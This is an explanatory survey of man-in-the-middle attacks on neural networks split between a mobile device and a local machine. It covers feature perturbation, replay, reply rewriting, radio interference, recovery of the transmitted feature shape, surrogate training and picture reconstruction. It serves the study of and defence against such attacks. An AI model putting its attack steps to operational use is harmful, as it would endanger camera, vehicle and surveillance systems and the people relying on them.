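# Man-in-the-middle attacks on neural networks split between a mobile device and a local device

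## How a neural network is split between two devices

Two devices can share the work of running one neural network. Engineers call this split inference, split computing or collaborative inference. Typically a phone, camera or sensor runs the early part of the network and sends the intermediate results to a stronger machine nearby, which runs the rest. In a man-in-the-middle attack, an attacker reads or changes messages between two parties who believe they are communicating directly. If the attacker changes the intermediate results of a split network, the second machine can compute a wrong answer.

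### Layers, features and classification

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. Each layer takes in a block of numbers, combines them using weights set during training, and passes a new block to the next layer. In an image classifier, the first block is the picture, with three colour values for every pixel. The blocks in between hold features, numbers that measure properties such as edges, textures and shapes. The last layer produces one score per class ("tree", "truck"), and the class with the highest score is the answer.

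A convolution layer passes many small filters over its input and produces a separate map for each filter, so its output can be much larger than the original picture. A pooling layer shrinks the data by keeping one value, often the maximum, from each small region. *Neurosurgeon* (Kang, Hauswald and colleagues, 2017) measured both effects in AlexNet, an image classifier. The first three convolution layers gave the largest outputs, and pooling layers cut the data by up to 4.7 times. The slowest layer was a fully connected layer late in the network, in which every input number feeds every output number. It took 45% of the running time on the mobile device. Splitting the network somewhere in the middle could therefore leave the mobile device with little computation to do and little data to send.

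### Why engineers split a network

The alternatives to splitting a network are to run all of it on the mobile device or to send the picture to a server. Kang and colleagues timed both options using AlexNet and a 152 KB image. The calculation took 382 milliseconds on a mobile processor, 81 on a mobile graphics chip and 6 on a server's graphics chip. But uploading the image took about 870 milliseconds over 3G, 180 over LTE and 95 over Wi-Fi, so data transfer made up over 94% of the total time when the server was used.

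Neurosurgeon, the scheduler that they built in response, runs the network on the phone up to some layer, sends that layer's output, and lets the server continue. Matsubara, Levorato and Restuccia (2021), in *Split Computing and Early Exiting for Deep Learning Applications*, a survey of the field, name it as the first split computing method they know of. For every layer j after which it could cut, the scheduler estimates the total delay:

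T(j) = (mobile time for layers 1 to j) + D(j)/B + (server time for the layers after j)

D(j) is the size of layer j's output, and B is the upload bandwidth. The scheduler picks the j with the smallest total or, if battery life matters more, the j that uses the least phone energy. For AlexNet, using Wi-Fi and the mobile graphics chip, the best split was between the last pooling layer and the first fully connected layer. This split halved the delay compared with running the whole network on the server.

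Under this formula, the cut point may move while the system runs, because bandwidth changes as a phone moves and server time rises when many users send requests at once. On LTE or 3G, the scheduler no longer cut AlexNet but ran all of it on the phone's graphics chip. To allow such changes, both machines in the prototype stored the complete network and ran only their share of it.

Kang and colleagues tried 48 combinations of neural network, processor and wireless link. When the scheduler was minimising delay, it split the network in only one of them and ran the whole network on either the phone or the server in the other 47. Much of the reported average speed-up of 3.1 times therefore came from choosing well between phone and server, and splitting contributed little.

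### One inference, step by step

The mobile part of the network, g, consists of the layers that run on the mobile device, and the local part, f, consists of the remaining layers, which run on the more powerful local device.

1. The device records an input x, say a photograph, and computes the transmitted features h = g(x).
2. It flattens h, which means writing the three-dimensional block of numbers out as one long row. It may also compress the row.
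3. It sends the row over the link. If the cut point can change, the other machine must know where to resume, and in the systems that Yousefi and Debroy (2026), in *Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference*, describe, the device sends the cut-point information along with the features.
4. The stronger machine restores the block, computes f(h) and picks the class with the highest score.

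Where the answer goes depends on the application. In *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference* (2025), the server returns it to the user. In *AdVAR-DNN*, Yousefi, Mounesan and Debroy (2025) model a system in which inference ends at the server with a class and a confidence value. That would suit cameras whose operator works on the server side.

Without lossy compression, splitting the network does not change its result. *Latency-Optimal Adaptive Split Inference for Privacy-Preserving Cloud-Edge-End Collaboration* (2026) explains that the output of one stage is the complete input of the next, so f(g(x)) equals the output of the undivided network as long as the weights and the order of the layers stay the same. The same property is a security weakness because the local part computes its answer from h alone and, without the photograph, has nothing to compare h with.

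### How much data crosses the link

In VGG19, an image classifier used in many of the attack experiments, h can be larger than the input picture. The name refers to 19 layers with weights, but the usual numbering also counts pooling layers, so "layer 20" is the last convolution layer. Its output is a 14 × 14 grid with 512 channels, or 100,352 numbers, which take up about 401 kB at 32 bits each. The input is a 224 × 224 colour picture, which takes up about 151 kB uncompressed at one byte per colour value. Matsubara and colleagues give an average JPEG size of 44.77 KB for pictures of these dimensions from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

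The other cut points that Yousefi and colleagues tested are no better. This table lists some of them, with sizes calculated at 32 bits per number.

| Network and cut point | Shape of h | Numbers | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, layer 3 | 27 × 27 × 192 | 139,968 | 560 kB |
| AlexNet, layer 10 | 13 × 13 × 256 | 43,264 | 173 kB |
| VGG19, layer 12 | 28 × 28 × 512 | 401,408 | 1,606 kB |
| VGG19, layer 20 | 14 × 14 × 512 | 100,352 | 401 kB |
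| MobileNet, layer 20 | 56 × 56 × 128 | 401,408 | 1,606 kB |
| MobileNet, layer 63 | 14 × 14 × 512 | 100,352 | 401 kB |

At the LTE speed that Kang and colleagues measured, sending the 401 kB from VGG19 would take almost half a second, compared with about a twentieth of a second for the JPEG. A plain split like this does the calculation on the device and then sends nine times as much data as the JPEG contains.

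### Bottlenecks and quantization

One remedy is to send fewer numbers. Some networks have a natural bottleneck, a layer whose output is smaller than the input picture, but in many newer designs, such as ResNet, it comes so late that the device would do most of the computation. Designers therefore add a small bottleneck layer at the cut point. The device runs a short encoder that ends in this bottleneck, and the stronger machine runs a decoder that rebuilds an approximation of the original features and feeds it to the remaining layers. Matsubara and colleagues cite an encoder with about 10,000 parameters, compared with 3.5 million in MobileNetV2, a complete network designed for phones. Because the rebuilt features are approximate, designers have to retrain the altered network, often by training it to reproduce the original network's outputs (knowledge distillation).

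Accuracy limits how narrow the bottleneck can be. Zhang, Abdi and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks to Latent Representations of Distributed Neural Networks in Split Computing*, added one to ResNet152, which classifies 78.31% of ImageNet validation pictures correctly without a bottleneck. Accuracy was 77.47% with 12 channels and 70.01% with 3. A 12-channel bottleneck on VGG19's 14 × 14 grid would send 2,352 numbers, or about 9 kB. The bottleneck's width also affects how easily an attacker can mislead the local part of the network.

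Quantization sends the same number of values but uses fewer bits for each. In the simplest version, the device divides the range between the smallest and largest values in h into equal steps and sends the index of the step nearest each value. Eight bits allow 256 steps and reduce the VGG19 features from 401 kB to 100 kB, which is still more than twice the size of the JPEG. Rounding loses some detail, so the final answer can occasionally change. A system can combine quantization with a bottleneck, which reduces the number of values.

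The Moving Picture Experts Group (MPEG), the body behind the common video formats, is developing a standard for compressing the features sent between the two devices, called Feature Coding for Machines. *Emerging Standards for Machine-to-Machine Video Coding* (Eimon, Adzic and colleagues, 2025) describes and tests it. The encoder shrinks the features with a learned transform, drops channels that matter little for the current input and arranges the rest in a flat frame. It then converts the 32-bit values to integers, usually of 10 bits, and compresses the frame with an ordinary video codec. On an object detection task, this reached an accuracy score of 62.30, compared with 63.71 for the undivided network, and used 90 to 95% less bandwidth than streaming video to a server for similar accuracy. The test split the network after the detector's entire feature-extracting section, so the camera would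 have to run a large share of the network itself.

### Prototypes and deployed systems

Eimon and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that most machine-to-machine vision systems still stream ordinary video to a server, which runs the entire network. MPEG's standard, intended for split inference between an edge device and a cloud server, is unfinished. MPEG issued a committee draft at its 154th meeting. Two meetings later the text became a Draft International Standard, according to SIGMM Records' *MPEG Column*, which leaves at least one more round before publication.

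Language models are a newer candidate for splitting. *Towards Large Model Feature Coding* (2026) describes split computing as a practical way to deploy large models, but adds that compression of their features remains underexplored. *Rethinking Edge-Device Collaborative LLM Inference for 6G AI Edge* (Wu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging measurements. Wu and colleagues linked a small Nvidia computer, standing in for the mobile device, to a server with a desktop graphics card, and split Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, after the first of its 32 layers. For a 200-token prompt (a token is a word or part of one), the device had to send 2.3 MB. Compared with running the whole model on the server, the split increased the time to the first token of the answer from 73 to 367 milliseconds and made every later token take about two and a half times as long. A text prompt is so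 short that sending it directly uses almost no bandwidth. The split's remaining advantage is that the raw text stays on the device, though Wu and colleagues warn that this does not guarantee confidentiality.

All these timings come from laboratory equipment. Little data exists on how many phones and cameras now in use send features over a link. The number is probably small, though a finished standard could increase it.

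### Adversarial perturbations and how researchers count success

An adversarial perturbation is a small change, computed on purpose, that makes a network give a wrong output. Most research adds it to the picture. In a split network an attacker on the link can add it to the transmitted features instead. Zhang and colleagues write the attacker's aim as finding a perturbation δ for which

arg max f(h + δ) ≠ y, with ‖δ‖ ≤ σ

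where y is the correct class, "arg max" picks the class with the highest score, and σ limits the size of δ.

A norm measures the size of a perturbation. The l∞ norm is the largest change to any single number. The l2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a limit on it allows large changes to a few numbers if the others barely change. Researchers state the limit as a perturbation budget, ε, but the same ε can mean different things. Zhang and colleagues define ε as the largest change to any one number under l∞, and as the average squared change under l2. With ε = 0.01, an l∞ attacker may change each number by at most 0.01, while an l2 attacker may change each by 0.1. Success rates under the two norms are therefore not directly comparable, even when ε is the same.

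Attacks also differ in the access they assume. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's weights and can calculate which direction to push each feature to do the most harm. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the weights, but what the attacker can observe varies. In score-based attacks, the attacker tries one change after another and sees the scores for all classes, while in decision-based attacks the attacker sees only the winning class. Yousefi and colleagues assume an attacker who sees neither the scores nor the winning class and works from features collected on the link.

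The attack success rate is roughly the share of attacked samples that end in a wrong output, and it depends on the baseline. Zhang and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet pictures that the network classified correctly before the attack, so they attribute every error to the attack. Yousefi and colleagues measure a fall in accuracy instead. Their attack passes the features through a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses data to a short code and generates similar data from it. Their baseline is the accuracy after that step with the attack strength at zero. For AlexNet cut at layer 3, the VAE alone reduced accuracy from 77.97% to 13%, and the attack at full strength reduced it to 3%. The success rate includes only the drop from 13% to 3%, although the much larger drop caused by the VAE would harm the victim just as much.

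## What the attacker on the link can see, change and know

A threat model states what an attacker can do and which attacks fall outside the analysis. In *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations*, Rescorla and Korver (2003) describe the usual threat model for the Internet. It assumes that the machines at both ends are not compromised and that the attacker has almost complete control of the channel between them. Most research on attacks against transmitted features also places the attacker on the channel and not in the machines.

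### The formal model

Zhang and colleagues give the formal version for split networks in a paper first posted in 2023 and later revised. They assume that the mobile device and the local machine communicate over an insecure network, and that an attacker can intercept h and modify it without detection. As before, the attacker looks for a perturbation δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ σ, that makes arg max f(g(x) + δ) ≠ y.

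By the time the attacker acts, the device has taken the picture x and computed g(x), so the attacker can choose only δ, which contains one number for every feature. Any wrong class counts as a success, except in a targeted attack, a harder variant in which the attacker wants one particular wrong class.

The formula leaves out the time limit that a real link imposes. An attacker who alters h in transit must choose δ after h arrives and before the local machine stops waiting, which rules out long searches. In *AI-Native Task-Oriented Semantic Communications over a Relay*, Sagduyu, Erpek and Yener (2026) dealt with this limit by training a small network in advance. Their attacker, a malicious radio relay, runs that network once per picture to obtain the perturbation.

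Zhang and colleagues argue for the threat by pointing out that devices send h over wireless networks, where eavesdropping is easy. This supports the assumption that an attacker can read h, but not that the attacker can change it. Rescorla and Korver point out that anyone with a suitable receiver can pick up a wireless transmission, but that removing or changing messages is much easier for an attacker on the path between sender and receiver. Yousefi and colleagues state that their study does not cover how an attacker would alter the features in transit.

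### Two meanings of "without detection"

A change to h can go unnoticed because the protocol does not detect it or because the altered features look normal, and different checks apply to each case. With authenticated encryption, the protocol rejects a message if even one bit has changed, however small δ is. On an unprotected link, the attacker can replace the message without the protocol detecting it. An ordinary checksum does not help, because the attacker can compute a new one for the replacement message.

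The receiving machine might check statistically whether h looks normal by comparing it with features from earlier pictures, or it might look at the answer. Yousefi and colleagues assume that very low confidence may set off an anomaly alarm, so their attacker wants the network to give wrong answers with high confidence. Ordinary noise complicates these checks. When Yousefi and Debroy added noise to VGG19's features, even severe noise barely reduced accuracy, so a slightly distorted h need not be a sign of an attack.

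A message can pass the protocol's checks even if its features look wrong, and it can fail them even if its features look normal. If an attacker fills h with random numbers on an unprotected link, the protocol accepts the message but the features look absurd. If the attacker resends features recorded the day before, they look normal because they are genuine, but a protocol that authenticates message numbers would reject them. Staying within the limit σ in the formula can help an attacker make the features look normal, but it can't help the message pass the protocol's checks.

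### Powers over the messages

An attacker who fully controls an unprotected link can do more than the formula describes. The simplest attack is to read and store features. Yousefi and colleagues assume that the attacker collects them passively over a long time, and in their experiments they gathered features from 50,000 pictures for each cut point. For VGG19 cut at layer 20, these features take up about 20 GB at 32 bits per number, which fits on a cheap memory card.

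Yousefi and colleagues also assume that the attacker does not know the cut point, although the device sends it over the same link. Unless the system protects the cut point separately, an attacker who can read h can read it too, so they assume a weaker attacker than the system would allow.

An attacker who can rewrite messages can also add δ to h or replace h with another block h′, and both are equally easy. Replacing h is mathematically the same as adding δ = h′ − h, but this δ may be very large. Zhang and colleagues study small additions. Yousefi and colleagues replace h with features that a VAE generates.

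The attacker could also change the cut-point field, though the attack by Yousefi and colleagues doesn't. In VGG19, layers 16, 18 and 20 all produce blocks of 14 × 14 × 512 numbers. If the device sent the output of layer 16 and the attacker changed the field to 20, the block would still have the dimensions the local machine expected, and the machine would skip the layers in between.

Replay means recording a message and sending it again later. Rescorla and Korver note that the attacker does not have to understand the message, which makes replay a serious alternative to the more elaborate attacks on split networks. Yousefi and colleagues used CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 equally common classes. An attacker who replayed a random recorded h would therefore send one from a picture of the wrong class 99 times in 100, without using any machine learning. If a camera mostly films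 an empty road, a random recording would usually lead to the right answer, but an attacker could wait until a person appears and then replay a recording of the empty road.

If the attacker delays or drops features, the answer arrives late or not at all. The formula does not cover this case because the network does not output a wrong class, but a late answer may be as harmful as a wrong one if the system is steering a vehicle.

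An attacker may also insert their own features as queries to the local part. The black-box attacks that Zhang and colleagues tested, both score-based and decision-based, depend on such queries. The attacker must therefore be able to send many extra requests over the connection and read the replies, or have access to an identical system elsewhere.

Inserted features can also cause harm directly. Rescorla and Korver observe that authenticating one side is enough to prevent a man-in-the-middle attack, and on the web that side is usually the server. An attacker then cannot interfere with the real device's connection but can still open another one and pose as a device. This is acceptable for an online shop, where customers prove their identity with a card number, but a server that acts on what its cameras send must verify that the data comes from its own cameras.

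Finally, the attacker may be able to read or alter the reply. An attacker who reads it gets a class label for each stored h, and one who can alter it may not need to attack the features.

### What the attacker lacks

In the strict model of Yousefi and colleagues, the attacker has only h. The attacker doesn't know the picture x, the weights of either part or the cut point, and controls neither device. The attacker may be able to recover some of this information from h.

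An attacker on the link may know the network's weights without breaking into the victim's device. In the system that Yousefi and colleagues model, as in Neurosurgeon, the mobile device stores the whole network. If a manufacturer puts the same network on every camera it sells, an attacker might buy one and copy the weights. White-box attacks, which assume the attacker knows the weights, are then a fair test.

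In *Exploiting Edge Features for Transferable Adversarial Attacks in Distributed Machine Learning* (2025), Rossolini and colleagues describe an attacker who reads h but perturbs pictures instead of h. The attacker uses the intercepted features to train a surrogate model, then computes the perturbations on the surrogate. Zhang and colleagues had left out surrogate attacks on h because every network has different features, so an attacker might have to train an impractical number of surrogates.

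| | Zhang and colleagues | Yousefi and colleagues | Rossolini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of h | Intercepts and modifies it | Collects it, later replaces it | Intercepts it only |
| What the attacker changes | h | h | The picture x |
| Weights | Known in white-box tests only | Unknown | Unknown |
| Cut point | Known in white-box tests | Unknown | Unknown |
| Answers | Scores or winning class in black-box tests | Not visible | Possibly visible |
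| Limit on the change | Norm of δ at most σ | No norm limit, but confidence should stay high | Norm of the change to x at most ε |
| Devices | Attacker controls neither | Both trustworthy | Weights stay out of reach, even after a break-in |

The row on devices needs some explanation. Rossolini and colleagues give two cases in which their attacker might exist. In one, the link uses encryption and the mobile part runs in a trusted execution environment, an area of the processor that the operating system cannot read. The attacker extracts a little data from that area through a side channel, for instance by exploiting how the processor handles instructions. This is too slow to copy the weights but fast enough to obtain h or the encryption key. With the key, an attacker also on the path might be able to change messages, although Rossolini and colleagues use the key only to read them.

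In the other case, a company offers the split network as a service, and the attacker is a paying user who has legitimate access to features and wants to harm other users. This case fits the method better, because the attacker must pair each h with the picture that produced it to train the surrogate. Someone who only intercepts features from another person's camera has no such pairs.

### Compromised devices and misleading pictures

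An attacker may instead take over one of the computing devices. *How Secure is Distributed Convolutional Neural Network on IoT Edge Devices?* (Mohammed, Odetola and Hasan, 2020) divided two image classifiers among Raspberry Pi computers and made one of the middle machines malicious. That machine held the weights of its own layer and received features from the machine before it, but had no access to the picture, the full architecture or the final class. Reversing the sign of every weight in one layer reduced the accuracy of LeNet, a small digit classifier, to zero for three of its five layers. Multiplying all of a layer's weights by a number between 0.6 and 1.4 had little effect, leaving LeNet's accuracy at 97.9% or higher.

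Encrypting the links would not have stopped this attacker, because the malicious machine was a legitimate recipient of the features. But encryption between the two end devices can prevent a relay that only forwards messages from reading them, since it doesn't need their contents.

The threat model also excludes tampering with the camera's input. Yousefi and colleagues mention earlier attacks in which researchers projected light onto a camera or used sound to disturb its image stabiliser. In these attacks, the mobile part of the network computes correct features from a misleading picture, and the link delivers them unaltered.

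### Getting onto the path

Messages between two machines usually pass through intermediate equipment, which can read, change or remove them. An attacker might gain these abilities by running a rogue access point (a Wi-Fi station that imitates a genuine one so that the victim's device joins it) or by taking over a relay between the camera and the server. An attacker elsewhere on the network can often send forged messages but may not be able to receive what the victims send.

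NIST's glossary uses *man-in-the-middle attack (MitM)* for any attack by someone positioned between two parties to intercept or alter their data. Rescorla and Korver reserve the term for attacks in which the attacker poses as each party to the other, and treat changing a message as a separate attack. Checking messages for changes is not enough to stop this impersonation. If a camera sets up a connection with the attacker, every message on it will pass the check, however well the connection is protected.

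### Adding a signal by radio

Some attackers can transmit but cannot replace anything. *Adversary-Aware Private Inference over Wireless Channels* (2025) describes a system in which the device scales its feature values and sends them directly as a radio signal, without first turning them into bits. If an attacker transmits a waveform w at the same moment, the server receives approximately

a·h + b·w + noise

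where a and b depend on the transmitted power and on how much each signal weakens along the way. The waveform shifts the features, but h is still there. Rescorla and Korver's comparison with paper letters fits well. It is easy to add marks to a letter in pen and hard to remove words, whereas someone who tampers with an electronic message in effect copies it onto a new sheet and changes whatever they like.

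Ordinary Wi-Fi and mobile networks send h as bits with error checks. Interference there usually damages a packet, which the sender then retransmits, so it is hard for an attacker to make slight, deliberate changes to the features this way. It is easier in semantic communication, where one neural network turns a picture into a radio signal and another at the receiver extracts its meaning. *Secure Semantic Communications via AI Defenses* (2026) describes interference that distorts the extracted features but is too mild to trigger retransmission.

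Radio attackers also face limits on power and timing. *TwinViT-DeepJSCC* (2026), a study of image transmission, limits the attacker's average power and distinguishes the power sent from the power that reaches the receiver. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025) examines timing in attacks on networks that recognise transmitters by their signals. The attacker must detect a transmission and align with it before interfering, and so misses the beginning. A prepared perturbation that missed the beginning did less damage than one that covered the whole signal, but more than one transmitted without alignment.

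Experiments that change features in software may therefore overstate what an attacker can do over the air. *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (2025), which studies networks that detect people's activity from Wi-Fi signals, treats its software attacks as an upper bound on over-the-air attacks, because the receiver's processing makes the most damaging radio signal intractable to compute.

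The relay that Sagduyu and colleagues studied can do more than an outside transmitter but less than a machine that carries all the traffic. The source broadcasts its signal to both the relay and the destination. The relay then transmits its own version, and the destination's network uses both signals. A malicious relay controls the second transmission within a power limit, but the destination also receives the direct signal. The attack still reduced accuracy substantially across the range of signal strengths. However, Sagduyu and colleagues gave the relay a large advantage by letting it train its attack with the weights of the destination's classifier.

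### Rewriting the reply instead

If a phone uploads features and the local machine sends its answer back over the same unprotected link, an attacker has little reason to alter the features. The attacker can instead change the answer, for example from "truck" to "tree", by altering a few bytes. This works every time, lets the attacker choose both the class and the confidence value, and requires no model weights, surrogate model or stored features.

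Rewriting the reply fails when the local machine acts on the result itself, because there is no reply to rewrite. The server in the system that Yousefi and colleagues model might do this, for instance by alerting a guard or opening a gate. The destination in the relay study also uses the class itself. In these cases, an attacker on the link has to alter the features instead.

Feature attacks could also matter when the server sends a reply that is harder to tamper with. The reply may take another route, or the system may authenticate only the short reply and leave the much larger features unprotected to save computation. Altered features also cause the server to log the same wrong answer that the device receives, whereas a forged reply leaves the correct answer in the log, where a later comparison would expose the attack. These designs are plausible, but the studies of feature attacks do not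 measure how common they are.

### Does a limit on the size of the change make sense?

Researchers first limited the norm of the perturbation δ in work on images, where a small norm stood for a change that people would not notice. Nobody looks at the message h, so an attacker who can rewrite it has no obvious reason to keep the norm of δ within the limit σ.

The objection predates research on split networks and applies even to pictures. Gilmer and colleagues, in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), found no real-world case that required a change people could not distinguish from the original. They concluded that defences against small perturbations lacked a strong security motivation. Carlini and colleagues, in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), concede that norm limits are "highly limited" as a description of real threats but defend them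 as a well-defined problem. They argue that a network that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers, but a network that withstands small changes may still fail. A low attack success rate at ε = 0.01 is therefore weak evidence of safety against someone who replaces h entirely.

Zhang and colleagues answer that the limit is a starting point for analysing the worst case. In the first version of their paper, they add that an outlier detector, a program that flags unusual data, could replace the human observer. They tested this on features of ResNet152 with a bottleneck, for five randomly chosen ImageNet classes. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to one set of features, and perturbations of at most 0.01 per number to another, using projected gradient descent (PGD), a white-box attack. The averages over 100 runs were as follows.

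| Features | Correctly classified | Flagged as outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 77.95% | 8.65% |
| PGD, at most 0.01 per number | 0.45% | 0.07% |
| Random noise | 20.78% | 100% |

The small PGD perturbations did more harm than the noise, and the detector almost never flagged them, even less often than it flagged unaltered features. But the noise was typically about a hundred times larger than the PGD changes and was not designed to look normal. The test therefore omits the attacker who matters most to the dispute, one who makes a large change that resembles real data. Replayed features are real data, so the detector should flag them about as often as other unaltered features, roughly 9% of the time, however far they are from the h they replace.

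A norm limit is easier to justify for a radio attacker, because the squared l2 norm of the added signal is proportional to its energy, which the transmitter's limited power physically restricts. An attacker who rewrites digital messages faces no equivalent limit.

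## What an eavesdropper learns from the transmitted features

An attacker who only reads the link changes no messages, so neither the protocol nor a statistical check on h can detect the eavesdropping. Encrypting the link prevents this, but the server has to decrypt the features to use them, and several studies of eavesdropping treat the server as the attacker. Their results are also relevant to an unencrypted link, where an eavesdropper receives the same features as the server. However, a server often also has the network's weights, and some of the attacks are much less effective without them.

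### Identifying the network and the cut point

An eavesdropper can learn something about which network and layer produced a message from its length alone. Among the cut points that Yousefi and colleagues used, only AlexNet cut at layer 3 sends 139,968 numbers. To find out whether the values of the numbers also differ, they compared four layers whose outputs all have the dimensions 14 × 14 × 512: layers 16 and 20 of VGG19, and layers 40 and 63 of MobileNet.

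They sorted the features with k-means, an algorithm that divides points into a chosen number of clusters so that each point lies close to the centre of its own cluster. They then measured the separation with the silhouette score. For a single point, let a be its average distance to the other points in its cluster, and b its average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. The point's score is

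s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

and the overall score is the average over all points. A score near 1 means tight clusters that lie far apart, and a score near 0 means clusters that overlap.

| What the clusters should separate | Silhouette score |
|---|---|
| VGG19 from MobileNet | 0.881 |
| VGG19 layer 16 from layer 20 | 0.763 |
| MobileNet layer 40 from layer 63 | 0.875 |
| Picture classes, VGG19 features | 0.24 |
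| Picture classes, MobileNet features | 0.25 |

At a silhouette score of 0.881, a typical point is about eight times as far from the other cluster as from its own, compared with about 1.3 times at a score of 0.25.

These scores measure how well k-means separated its clusters, not whether the clusters match the two networks. In the plot for VGG19 and MobileNet, one cluster contained far more points than the other. Yousefi and colleagues think this happened because one network's features are more consistent. Alternatively, the larger cluster may have contained features from both networks. The silhouette score cannot rule this out, but counting the correctly sorted features would have shown whether it did.

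Clustering also doesn't tell the attacker which network produced each group of features. The groups may still be enough for AdVAR-DNN, which needs a separate generator for each network and cut point but doesn't need the network's name. To identify the network, an attacker could run well-known networks on their own pictures and look for similar features, though this would work less well if the victim had retrained the network.

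The features h that the device sends must contain information about the picture's class, because the remaining layers on the server compute the class from them. The scores for picture classes are low because the classes don't form separate clumps that k-means could find, and an attacker needs a trained network to extract the information.

### Recovering the shape of the features

The device flattens h before sending it. An eavesdropper may therefore see 100,352 numbers in a row without knowing that they form 512 maps of 14 × 14. In *Exploiting Edge Features for Transferable Adversarial Attacks in Distributed Machine Learning*, Rossolini and colleagues show how an attacker on the link can work out the arrangement from a batch of messages.

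The method works because neighbouring points in a picture usually belong to the same object or background, so their features tend to rise and fall together from one picture to the next. When the device writes out a feature map row by row, horizontal neighbours stay next to each other, but vertical neighbours end up one row length, W, apart. The flattened message therefore has a pattern that repeats every W numbers.

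To find W, the attacker collects N messages of d numbers each and stacks them as the rows of a matrix X. After subtracting the average message from every row, the attacker calculates the covariance matrix

Σ = XᵀX / N

The entry in row i and column j is large if the i-th and j-th numbers rise and fall together, and close to zero if they are unrelated. A plot of Σ shows a grid of blocks, each W numbers wide, which an attacker can count by eye. To automate this, Rossolini and colleagues take the mean μᵢ of each row of Σ and calculate the autocorrelation, which measures how well the list of means matches a copy of itself shifted by k places:

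R(k) = Σᵢ μᵢ · μᵢ₊ₖ

Here Σ is an ordinary sum over i. The estimate of W is the shift k at which R has its highest peak. The shift k = 0 is excluded because R must rise before a peak and fall after it.

The mean μᵢ equals the covariance between the i-th number and the average of the whole message. Features at the edge of a picture probably vary with that average differently from features in the middle, which would make μ rise and fall once per row. An attacker can therefore calculate the means without building Σ, which would have ten billion entries for VGG19 cut at layer 20.

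Once W is known, the height H and the number of channels C must satisfy H × C = d/W, which has many solutions. Rossolini and colleagues assume the pictures are square, as they are in most test collections, so H = W and C = d/W². For the VGG19 example, this gives 100,352/196 = 512 channels. If the camera takes wide pictures, the attacker also needs to know their proportions, which convolution layers generally preserve.

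With 512 messages, the estimate was correct for every network and cut point tested. In tests with batches of 2 to 256 messages, the peaks became less clear as the batches shrank. A video camera might send 512 messages within a minute, but successive frames of a still scene are almost identical, so an attacker would probably have to collect for longer to get the same variety.

The method also depends on the order in which the software writes the numbers. Rossolini and colleagues assume that it writes one complete map after another. Some software instead writes the values of all channels for one point before moving to the next. The pattern would then repeat every C numbers, and an attacker who mistook C for the row length would get the shape wrong. The mistake would often be easy to notice, because d/C² is usually not a whole number.

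### Training a surrogate model

With the shape of h known, an attacker can train a network to imitate the victim's. Rossolini and colleagues build their surrogate from VGG16, a smaller relative of VGG19, which they cut in two. Its features at the cut rarely have the same dimensions as h, so they add layers that convert the output of the first half to the shape of h, and more layers that convert it back for the second half. They then train the surrogate to minimise

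L = α · ‖g(x) − ĝ(x)‖² + β · L_out

where ĝ is the surrogate's first half, including the added layers. The first term is small if ĝ produces the same features as the victim's mobile part for the same picture. The second term, L_out, compares the final answers, and its form depends on what the attacker can see. If the scores for all classes are visible, it measures the difference between the two sets of probabilities. If the attacker sees only the winning class, it penalises the surrogate for giving that class a low probability. If the attacker sees no answers at all, the picture's true class takes the place of the winning class. Both weights, α and β, were 0.5.

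Rossolini and colleagues ran their experiments on three target networks with CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. They split the collection's 10,000 test pictures, which the target networks had not seen in training, in half. They trained the surrogates on one half and attacked pictures from the other. For comparison, they also trained surrogates without the feature term.

One of the attacks, GFCS, uses the surrogate to find promising directions for changing the picture and checks them by querying the target, at most 100 times per picture. The table gives the success rates against ResNet56 for changes with an l2 norm of at most 1.0.

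| What the surrogate learned from | Without features | With features |
|---|---|---|
| True classes only | 67.4% | 95.7% |
| The target's winning class | 66.3% | 93.5% |
| The target's scores for all classes | 69.6% | 96.7% |

The features helped the surrogate far more than the answers did. Even a surrogate that had seen all the scores did much worse than one that had seen features and no answers. When the only labels were the true classes, adding the features also reduced the average number of queries in successful attacks from 23 to 9.

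All the success rates for ResNet56 are multiples of 1/92, which suggests that only 92 pictures were attacked, perhaps 100 minus those the network already misclassified. With so few pictures, the exact rates are uncertain by several percentage points, but the gap between the columns is too wide to be due to chance.

GFCS uses the target's answers during the attack, even if the surrogate was not trained on them. PGD, the white-box attack from the outlier experiment, needs no queries here because the attacker runs it on the surrogate and then gives the altered picture to the target. Rossolini and colleagues let PGD change each colour value by at most 8 levels out of 255. Its success rate rose from 61% without the transmitted features to 96% with them.

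The surrogate's cut should be about as deep as the target's, but the attacker doesn't know how deep that is. When the target's cut was deep and the surrogate's very shallow, matching the features made the attack less successful than ignoring them. However, an attacker can train several surrogates with different cuts on the same data and keep the one that classifies unaltered pictures best, since the most accurate surrogates tended to produce the most successful attacks.

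To carry out these attacks, an eavesdropper must have pictures paired with their features, here 5,000 pairs, and interception alone does not supply the pictures. Because the attacks perturb the picture x, the eavesdropper must also get the altered picture into the mobile part of the network, and access to the link does not help with that.

An attacker could in principle also use the surrogate to attack the link. Its second half, with the added layers, accepts features of the same shape as h, so the attacker might use it to calculate a perturbation for h itself. Rossolini and colleagues did not try this.

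### Reconstructing the picture

Feature inversion means estimating the picture x from h = g(x). Exact recovery is usually impossible because the layers discard detail, so many slightly different pictures lead to nearly the same features. *Conditioning Source and Velocity* (Perera, Merlos and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to work from 2015 and 2016 that used it to find out how much of a picture a network retains. He, Zhang and Lee turned it into an attack on split networks in 2019. *Measuring Data Reconstruction Defenses in Collaborative Inference Systems* (Yang, Li and colleagues) describes He, Zhang and Lee's two methods. Both groups are concerned with a server that tries to recover its users' pictures.

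The white-box method searches for a picture whose features match the ones received:

x̂ = arg min ‖g(x) − h‖² + λR(x)

The term R(x) is large for unnatural pictures, such as those in which neighbouring pixels differ sharply, and λ sets its weight. The attacker starts with a random picture and improves it step by step. The attacker needs the weights of g to do this and has to repeat the whole search for every picture.

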